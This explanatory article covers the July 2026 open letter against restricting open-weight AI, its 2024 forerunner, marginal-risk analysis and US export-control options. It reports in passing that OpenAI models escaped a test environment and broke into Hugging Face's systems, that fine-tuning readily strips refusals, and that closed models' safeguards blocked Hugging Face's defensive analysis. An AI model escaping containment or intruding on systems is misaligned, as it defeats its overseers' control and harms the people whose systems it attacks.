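# The July 2026 open letter on open-weight AI, its 2024 forerunner, and the split among AI developers

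## What are open-weight models, and how could a government restrict them?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on AI models that anyone can download. Its 25 original signatories were technology companies, investors and industry groups, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, which signed late. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to sign. Developers split because downloadable models are cheap to distribute and give users control, but their makers can never take them back, and because these models compete with the hosted ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

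A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. The developer then saves the finished weights as files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without further help from the developer.

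An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through a hosted service. Strictly, "open-source" means more than open-weight, though people in the policy debate often use it for both. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes a spectrum from closed models to fully open-source models, whose components are all available; open-weight developers fall in between and usually withhold their training code and data. The difference hardly matters for what a government can restrict, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

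Changing an open-weight model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training it further on new data to alter what it does. This takes far less work than building a model from scratch, and people do it on a large scale. American Action Forum reports more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share models.

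A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so which models qualify changes from year to year. The strongest American models are closed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM series. American debates about openness therefore often become debates about China.

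### What a developer can do after release

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records could pay a developer for a hosted one. The hospital would send each record over the internet to the developer's servers, which would return a summary, and it would never hold the model's weights. The developer can watch for misuse, as far as contracts and privacy law allow, block accounts it distrusts, and switch the model off. If somebody finds a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can patch its own servers, which fixes the problem for every customer.

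The hospital could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines on site. Patient records would stay in the building, and no supplier could retire the version the staff rely on. The developer may not know that the hospital uses the model. If the developer finds a fault, it can only publish a corrected version and hope the hospital installs it, because it has no access to the hospital's copy.

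The hospital could also pay a cloud company to run the open-weight model for it. The cloud company would then have most of the powers that a closed model's developer has. It knows who the customer is, and it can suspend the account or stop offering the model. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device, so much of the use of the largest ones probably goes through cloud companies.

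Real organisations choose self-hosting for the same reasons as the hospital. American Action Forum reports that AT&T, the US telecoms company, now relies on open models, some of them Chinese, for about 25 per cent of its AI use and expects the share to reach 80 per cent, citing cost, control over its data and choice of supplier. Hugging Face had a more urgent reason in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into its systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender handling attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which let it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and keep its sensitive data in-house. The model was useful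 because no provider could refuse the work, and it would be useful to an attacker for the same reason.

By contrast, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). According to Lawfare, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a permissive licence, for anyone to download. No American or Chinese official can now cut off all users' access to GLM-5.2,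 as the Commerce Department's order did with Fable 5.

The signatories of the July 2026 letter acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that "modified versions are difficult to trace ...". A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing, and Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that this is quick and easy.

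A developer cannot regain control of a model version it has already published, but it still sets the licence, the legal terms attached to the files, and can decide to keep the next version closed. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that the licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. That requirement constrains a big cloud company with lawyers and a reputation, but does very little to constrain an anonymous user.

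### Acting before publication

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint here is a step that a few identifiable parties have to go through, and where the government has some power over them. The two candidates before publication are the chips a developer trains on and the decision to release the model.

Chips are the easier of the two to control because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. The latest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under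 a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip capacity, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work between sites. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

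The rule covers the chips and their use, but not rented computing as such. One likely reason is that the Commerce Department has treated cloud services as outside its export powers. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites advisory opinions to this effect going back to 2009. The bill that IAPS analyses would change the statute.

Chip controls restrict hardware suppliers and data centre operators, and through them the Chinese developers who need the computing power. Developers can get around the controls with chips made in China or with smuggled chips, which CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) lists among the ways Chinese developers build their models. The controls also do nothing about models that already exist, so a hospital running one on its own server would be unaffected. Running a finished model takes much less computing than training one, and Sharma reports that eight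 Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model working on their hardware the day it came out.

A government could require pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities, or go further and require a licence to publish. Testing matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer of a closed model can fix problems the tests missed after release. The essay *Responsibility follows control* argues that the strongest reason to restrict a release is that it cannot be undone, but supports blocking one only when safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models do.

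US export law had taken nearly the opposite approach. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on model weights themselves. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, whose weights developers already kept private, but left out open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes. *The Open Weight Paradox* attributes the omission to an exemption for "published" technology, which automatically covers any freely downloadable model. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights.

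Extending export controls to open weights would be awkward because a public download page serves every country at once. A licence to export the weights would therefore amount to a licence to publish them. Just Security has argued that such controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. The controls may also face a constitutional obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime.

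Even the June order, which concerned closed models, had a disputed legal basis. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that a hosted model's weights never leave US territory and that only access to its capability crosses the border. A Harvard Law Review essay on the order examines whether such access is an "export".

Any release rule binds only developers within the government's jurisdiction, and only until they publish. A US rule would cover Meta or Nvidia but not Moonshot, whose releases fall under Beijing's authority. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) judged in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Common international rules could in principle narrow this gap in coverage, but according to SIPRI, how far existing multilateral export-control standards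 apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

### Acting once copies circulate

After a model's files are published, a government can no longer control them, but it can still regulate some of the people who use them. Cloud companies are the most promising target because they are large and few, they know their customers, and many of them are American. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes most export controls in this area but says that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. According to Sharma, the measures that the Trump administration was reportedly weighing in the summer of 2026 included an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

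Such an order would bind American hosts and, through them, the customers who cannot afford the hardware for a very large model. It would not cover foreign hosts or anyone who runs a model on their own machines. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues more generally that a US ban would not reduce the cybersecurity threat, because the rest of the world could still use the models. A hosting rule would also have to define a Chinese model, which is difficult because there are thousands of fine-tuned Qwen derivatives, some of them made by developers who are not Chinese. Lawfare noted that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model built on Qwen in June.

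Public purchasing rules are the most reliable way for a government to restrict open-weight models, but also the narrowest. A government can decide what runs on its own computers, and it has ways to check. Sharma finds that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through Pentagon systems, federal contracts and state devices. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. She doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. Purchasing rules bind only agencies and their contractors, so a private hospital or AT&T can keep using the models, except perhaps in government work.

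The remaining option is to act against a developer by name, usually through the Commerce Department's Entity List. US companies cannot ship goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the list without a licence, which officials are likely to refuse (Malay Mail, 2026). The list governs what Americans supply to the listed firm, so on its face it would not stop the hospital from downloading Kimi K3. American Action Forum reverses the direction of the restriction when it writes that listing Chinese labs would cut off US access to their technology.

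Financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July were "on the table", can go further, because they can bar Americans from paying a firm or contracting with it. If sanctioned, Moonshot would lose American customers of its paid service, and the large US hosts that need a separate agreement under the Kimi K3 licence could no longer sign one. The hospital has paid Moonshot nothing and signed nothing, and whether a free download counts as dealing with a sanctioned company is a harder legal question.

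CNAS nonetheless considers pressure on the developers a more durable policy than banning Chinese models or ignoring their risks. Sharma argues that the countries adopting Chinese models come to depend on the next release more than on the weights they already have. If she is right, a government that denies Moonshot chips or revenue may delay or weaken Kimi K3's successor, though the copies of K3 that people downloaded after 27 July 2026 will keep working.

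## What did the open letter of March 2024 ask for?

In an open letter dated 25 March 2024, 23 civil-society organisations and 24 academics asked the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to judge open-weight models by the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools. They also asked her to prefer narrow remedies to broad limits on the weights. No US rule then limited who could publish model weights, and the letter was a response to the Commerce Department's request for public comment on whether one should.

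The inquiry stemmed from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which required the Commerce Secretary to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and report back with recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, ran the consultation. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) opened the consultation on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, counted more than 50 questions. The inquiry covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

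Supporters of openness had organised before the March 2024 letter. In October 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which drew 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse both open and proprietary models, and called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, who all signed as individuals. The statement called for investment in open approaches, but it didn't propose a way for governments to decide whether a particular release was too dangerous, as the March 2024 letter later did.

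### Three points of consensus

According to the Open Source Initiative, which also signed the letter, Mozilla drafted it with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), set out three points on which the signatories agreed.

The letter's first point was that open models bring large benefits and that policy should extend them. Small firms and researchers can adapt an open model cheaply, regulators and journalists can check it for discrimination, and outside experts can study its safety. Much of the supporting evidence concerned ordinary open-source software, such as an estimate that it is worth more than $8 trillion. This evidence applies to open models only by analogy, and the estimate is weak evidence of the value of open weights.

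The signatories' second request was that policy rest on "clear evidence of marginal risks". For example, they argued that anyone who claims open models make disinformation campaigns easier should compare them with what a propagandist can already do using Photoshop or a closed image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They also urged the department not to judge a model's danger only by the computing power used to train it.

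Third, the signatories argued that the government should choose among many possible remedies and fit each one to a well-defined risk. They conceded that "there are some situations where openness may exacerbate risks from AI", but opposed broad export controls on weights, which they thought could be impractical, damaging to small firms and perhaps unconstitutional. They compared such controls to earlier American limits on exporting encryption, which had held back online commerce, and cited two appeals court opinions that treated source code as protected speech, though one of the courts had since withdrawn its opinion. They expected enforcement of existing laws, such as those on civil rights and unfair trade, to work better.

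Alan Estevez, who ran the department's export-control bureau, had said in December 2023 that his team was working on what to do about large language models. The signatories therefore asked for a public comment period before any export controls were imposed. They also wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to take part in the decision, "not just the agencies that oversee national security", and sent copies of the letter to 23 other officials, including the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. They also asked for research funding and better standards for testing and releasing open models, but not for a promise never to restrict weights.

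### Which AI developers signed?

Two of the 23 organisations develop AI models: the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and EleutherAI, both non-profits that publish their models' weights. The others include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. No large commercial developer is among the 23. The absent companies include Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which had all released open-weight models by then, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

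The signatories described themselves as civil-society organisations and academic researchers. Companies fitted neither description, so their absence is not evidence that any refused to sign. They could also send the NTIA their own comments. The list reveals little about corporate positions. Pineau, for example, signed as a professor at McGill University, although a research paper from the previous month gave her affiliation as Meta.

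When it announced the letter, Mozilla (2024) criticised companies that keep their models closed, writing that fears of misuse concealed "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". Mozilla gave no evidence in the announcement about any particular company's motives, and the accusation does not appear in the joint letter.

### How marginal risk works

The letter's second point came from the paper that lists Pineau under Meta. In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create relative to closed models, older technologies or another relevant baseline. They proposed six steps for estimating it. Phishing makes a simple example, with invented numbers:

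1. Describe the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here, small-time fraudsters send emails that imitate a bank.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. With templates and closed chatbots, the fraudsters already send 10,000 emails a year.
3. Account for existing defences. Spam filters stop 90 per cent of the emails, so 1,000 reach a customer.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. After an open model comes out, the fraudsters send 12,000 emails a year and use the model to write 5,000 of them. The filters still stop 90 per cent, so 1,200 get through. The marginal risk is 200 extra emails in customers' inboxes.
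5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. If email companies improve their filters to stop 91 per cent, 1,080 emails get through and the increase shrinks to 80.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate in step 4 assumes that fraudsters would otherwise have gone on sending 10,000 emails. If they would have sent 11,000 anyway, 1,100 would have passed the old filters, and the model added only 100.

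Of the 5,000 phishing emails that criminals wrote with the open model, they would have sent 3,000 by other means, and the filters stop most of the rest. A newspaper could still truthfully report that they had written 5,000 with the model. The result depends heavily on the baseline, because an open model may add a lot compared with web search but very little compared with a closed chatbot whose safeguards are easy to evade. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

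They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot show on its own that open models have increased the danger.

They then worked through two cases. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, attackers already had free tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. For this rating, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. By July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, AI systems were far more capable than in early 2024, so the rating cannot be assumed to still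 hold.

They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and once somebody shares the fine-tuned model, non-experts can use it too. The safeguards are easy to remove, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop. They still did not recommend withholding general-purpose image models, because too many copies were already in circulation. They favoured action against models tailored to this abuse and against the sites that spread the images. A high marginal risk therefore justifies restricting weights only if the restriction would work.

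The advocates passed over this second case. Mozilla's summary cited the research for "limited evidence" of new risks from open models, and the only comparison the letter worked through was on disinformation, where the result favors openness. Kapoor and colleagues had found that, for most kinds of misuse, nobody had done the research needed to tell whether open models add risk. Eight of the letter's 24 academic signatories were also among the paper's 25 authors, as was Kevin Bankston, the letter's contact at CDT. This overlap does not weaken the paper's reasoning, but it means that the letter cannot count as outside confirmation of it.

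Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh added risks against added benefits. They also acknowledged that it deals with known kinds of misuse and does not cover unforeseen dangers. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, which are the main worry for some critics of open release.

### From monitoring to promotion

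The NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. The agency adopted marginal risk as its test and noted that commenters generally agreed. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for comparable closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

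The third condition makes sense for a government deciding whether to stop a release, since blocking a model does little good if people already have an equivalent one. But it can hide a gradual increase in harm. If each of five successive models lets through 50 more phishing emails than the one before, no single release looks serious, but the total increase is 250. The NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

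The agency concluded that the evidence available in mid-2024 was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. For instance, it judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It also saw a problem with waiting for proof, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. The evidence for restricting a model therefore "might arise only after" its release, when restriction no longer works.

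NTIA's *Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, dealt with that difficulty by proposing to use closed models as an early warning. The strongest models are usually closed at first, and open ones catch up later. The agency called this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model can find serious software flaws and open models take nine months to match it, officials have about that long to study the danger and prepare. The NTIA wanted the government to list possible risks, with warning signs, thresholds and planned responses for each. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before their weights become public.

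If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could consider allowing access only through a hosted service or, in the extreme case, forbidding release altogether. The NTIA said the marginal risks would have to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits to justify such steps. Like the letter's signatories, it distrusted simple measures of a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion weights, fell outside the executive order's definition, but on several tests it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which fell within it. The agency acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

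The report gave the signatories most of what they wanted. The Open Technology Institute, a signatory, welcomed it the day it came out, in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). It is impossible to say how much the letter contributed, because the NTIA had hundreds of other comments and could read the marginal-risk paper itself. The Biden administration stayed close to the report's position when it left open-weight models out of its January 2025 export control.

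President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in 2025, and his administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It cites the familiar benefits of control over data and choice of supplier, as well as academics' need for weights in rigorous experiments. It also makes the geopolitical argument that America needs "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become global standards.

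The section lists five actions. Three would give startups and researchers more access to computing power and other AI resources, partly through a market in which they could buy computing time without long contracts. Another calls for a new national research strategy. The last instructs the NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The Open Source Initiative noted that the NTIA had also run the 2024 consultation. The section doesn't mention thresholds, monitoring or pre-release testing for open models, and it leaves whether to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer".

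### The two letters compared

A year after the Action Plan, supporters of open weights again thought they had to defend them. Willison says Microsoft "shepherded" the July 2026 letter, which he reads as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limit on them. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

| | March 2024 letter | July 2026 letter |
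|---|---|---|
| Authors and signatories | Drafted by Mozilla and CDT; 23 civil-society organisations and 24 academics | Led by Microsoft; 25 signatories at launch, more than 270 by 3 August |
| Addressee | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, with copies to 23 officials | US policymakers in general |
| Trigger | The NTIA's consultation and talk of export controls on models | Fear of new US limits on open weights |
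| Treatment of risk | Openness may worsen some risks; compare open models with closed ones and existing tools | Released weights are beyond recall, but defenders need them and closed models can fail too |
| Main requests | Evidence of marginal risk, narrow remedies, a say for agencies outside national security | No premature restrictions, more computing power and shared training resources, room for legitimate distillation |

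Of the 23 organisations that signed in 2024, only Mozilla and EleutherAI also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories were mainly civil-rights groups and academics in 2024 and mainly companies in 2026. The 2024 letter gave civil rights and independent research as much space as economic growth. The 2026 letter is closer to the Action Plan because it emphasises American leadership and computing power for startups. It also does not specify which agencies should take part in a decision on restrictions.

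Both letters place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, but they ask for different evidence. The 2024 letter called for evidence of marginal risk, which testers could in principle supply before a release by comparing the new model with existing ones. The 2026 letter does not mention marginal risk and favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that standard is harder to meet in time, because the harm from publishing a model's weights usually can't be demonstrated until they are public.

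## What prompted the letter of July 2026?

When the letter appeared, American companies could generally download and run Chinese open-weight models, except on some government work. Officials had discussed restricting their use since at least 2025, mostly in private. Two events in the summer of 2026 made restrictions look much more likely. In June a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two closed models, and on 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones.

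### Restrictions that stalled in 2025

In the week of the letter, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four measures that officials had considered the year before.

| Measure | Who considered it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions | Commerce Department | Put several Chinese AI labs on the list, which Axios says would effectively cut off US access without a licence |
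| Security advisory | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Warned US companies about Chinese labs, without binding anyone |
| Hosting order | White House | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Used the department's existing powers over foreign technology against Chinese open models |

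The hosting order might have had the same effect as a ban. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) that it is virtually impossible to tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights. If so, no cloud company could honestly guarantee that a Chinese model was secure, and a cautious company would stop offering it.

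McGuire favours the supply-chain route. Under his version, the Commerce Department would bar US businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies' own services and bar US cloud companies from hosting their models. Downloading a Chinese model at home would not be a crime. The approach has precedents, since the government has already banned sales of Chinese cars and routers on national security grounds.

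Axios relied on unnamed sources for all of this, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions. One source close to the administration described three of the measures, and another described the supply-chain rules. Those rules seem to have progressed furthest, because the Commerce Department had circulated a draft inside the government by the summer of 2025. The White House published its AI Action Plan, which has a section encouraging open-weight models, that same summer.

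According to Axios, officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four efforts. In Congress, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill in April 2026 that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copied American models, and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). The bill targeted how developers built their models, so it would have applied to closed Chinese models as well as open ones.

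### How far had American companies adopted Chinese models?

Meanwhile, American companies were using more Chinese models. The most widely quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models process and providers charge for. Park, summarising a CNBC investigation of 7 July for the news site Forkast, reports that Chinese models had handled at least 30 per cent of companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, peaking at 46 per cent. Their share was 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025.

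Later reports put the share higher still, but their figures differ. An August article in Fortune (2026) gives a record 58 per cent of American firms' tokens by mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60 per cent and an estimate of 63 per cent for the first week of July. That estimate conflicts with a record of 58 per cent a week or so later. By all of these figures, the share rose steeply within a year.

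However, OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to American business as a whole. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. The figures also exclude large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Token shares also overstate Chinese models' share of spending. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) gives prices of $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. At those prices, a company that bought 60 million output tokens from DeepSeek and 40 million from Anthropic would pay DeepSeek about $52 and Anthropic $2,000. The Chinese model would have 60 per cent of the tokens but less than 3 per cent of the spending.

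Spending data show a much smaller shift. Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending, found that 6.1 per cent of businesses buying AI in July paid for a platform that serves open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. This measure has the opposite weakness, since it misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

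Some well-known American technology companies had adopted Chinese models by then. Gordon reports that Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A ban on Chinese models would have affected some American developers' products.

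Two House committees, on homeland security and on China, were already investigating American companies' use of Chinese models before K3 existed. ChinaTechNews.com's *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) reports that they had opened the joint investigation by 9 July. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026) quotes Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS, who expected both Congress and the executive branch to make clear that they did not want companies adopting these models.

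### The June order against Anthropic

Until June 2026 the administration had taken a mostly voluntary approach to new models. An executive order of 2 June set up a mechanism that companies could choose to join for working with the government on frontier releases. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export order that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. The order banned access by foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

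According to Gordon, the government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the cyber capabilities of Mythos, the more powerful model on which Fable is based. Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders could do little to check either account.

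Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Developers of open-weight models had even more reason to worry about such a standard, because their models' safeguards are so easy to remove. If a single loophole is enough for a closed model to fail a test, a highly capable open-weight model would fail it too.

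Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based its worldwide licence requirement partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls this use of the rule unprecedented. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

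On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the licence requirement altogether. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

The government's concern about AI models went beyond Anthropic, although only Anthropic received a binding order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that officials had singled out the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. But OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this preview lasted about two weeks, and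 that a White House official insisted that companies needed no permission to release a model.

Both cases involved closed American models, but the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a leading model off the market within hours, without a new law or any public explanation. After that, a company that relied on open-weight models could no longer assume that the administration's dislike of regulation would protect those models.

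### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 and began selling access to it on 16 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which made it the largest open-weight model yet. The model consists partly of 896 specialised components called experts but activates only 16 at a time, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests.

Moonshot's claims about K3's performance were more modest than many headlines. The company wrote that K3 "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. It admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and those two models, and warned that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The much-repeated claim that K3 was competitive with Fable and substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol came from one test, in which models had up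 to 24 hours to speed up low-level code for AI chips. Gordon's launch-day report presented it as a claim about the model as a whole.

Some of Moonshot's comparisons are also hard to interpret because the closed models' safeguards may have interfered. On one long coding benchmark, Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledged may have lowered its score. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, 10 per cent of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity guard. These results matter to users who would run into the same safeguards, but they are weaker evidence of the underlying models' capabilities.

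K3 also ranked highly in outside evaluations. Developers in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means writing the part of a program that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Uren reports that K3 came third in Artificial Analysis' general index and second in Vals AI's.

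K3 surprised Washington. In April the US government's AI testing centre had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the American leaders, and Gordon writes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* concluded that America's commanding lead was gone. That conclusion was too strong, given Moonshot's own account, and a later test by the US and British governments put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

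K3 undercut the best American models but was expensive for a Chinese one. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The output price was 70 per cent below Fable's $50, but more than three times the $4.40 that Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2. McGuire points out that some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost less than K3. GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 was a more obvious choice for a company that cared only about price. K3 threatened American developers' hold on the demanding work for which customers had been paying them a premium.

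Moonshot recommended running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, so few companies could have run it on their own machines. Most American users would have had to buy access from Moonshot or a cloud company, which made K3 especially vulnerable to a hosting order like the one officials had considered in 2025.

### The week before the letter

Discussion of the stalled measures resumed when K3 arrived. Axios attributes this to the strength of the new Chinese models, new fears about cybersecurity, and changes in personnel. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been an important opponent of restrictions, had left, and officials focused on national security had gained influence. That week, on 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. Those models were closed and had their safeguards switched off, but the intrusion showed what a similarly capable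 open-weight model might do if someone removed its safeguards.

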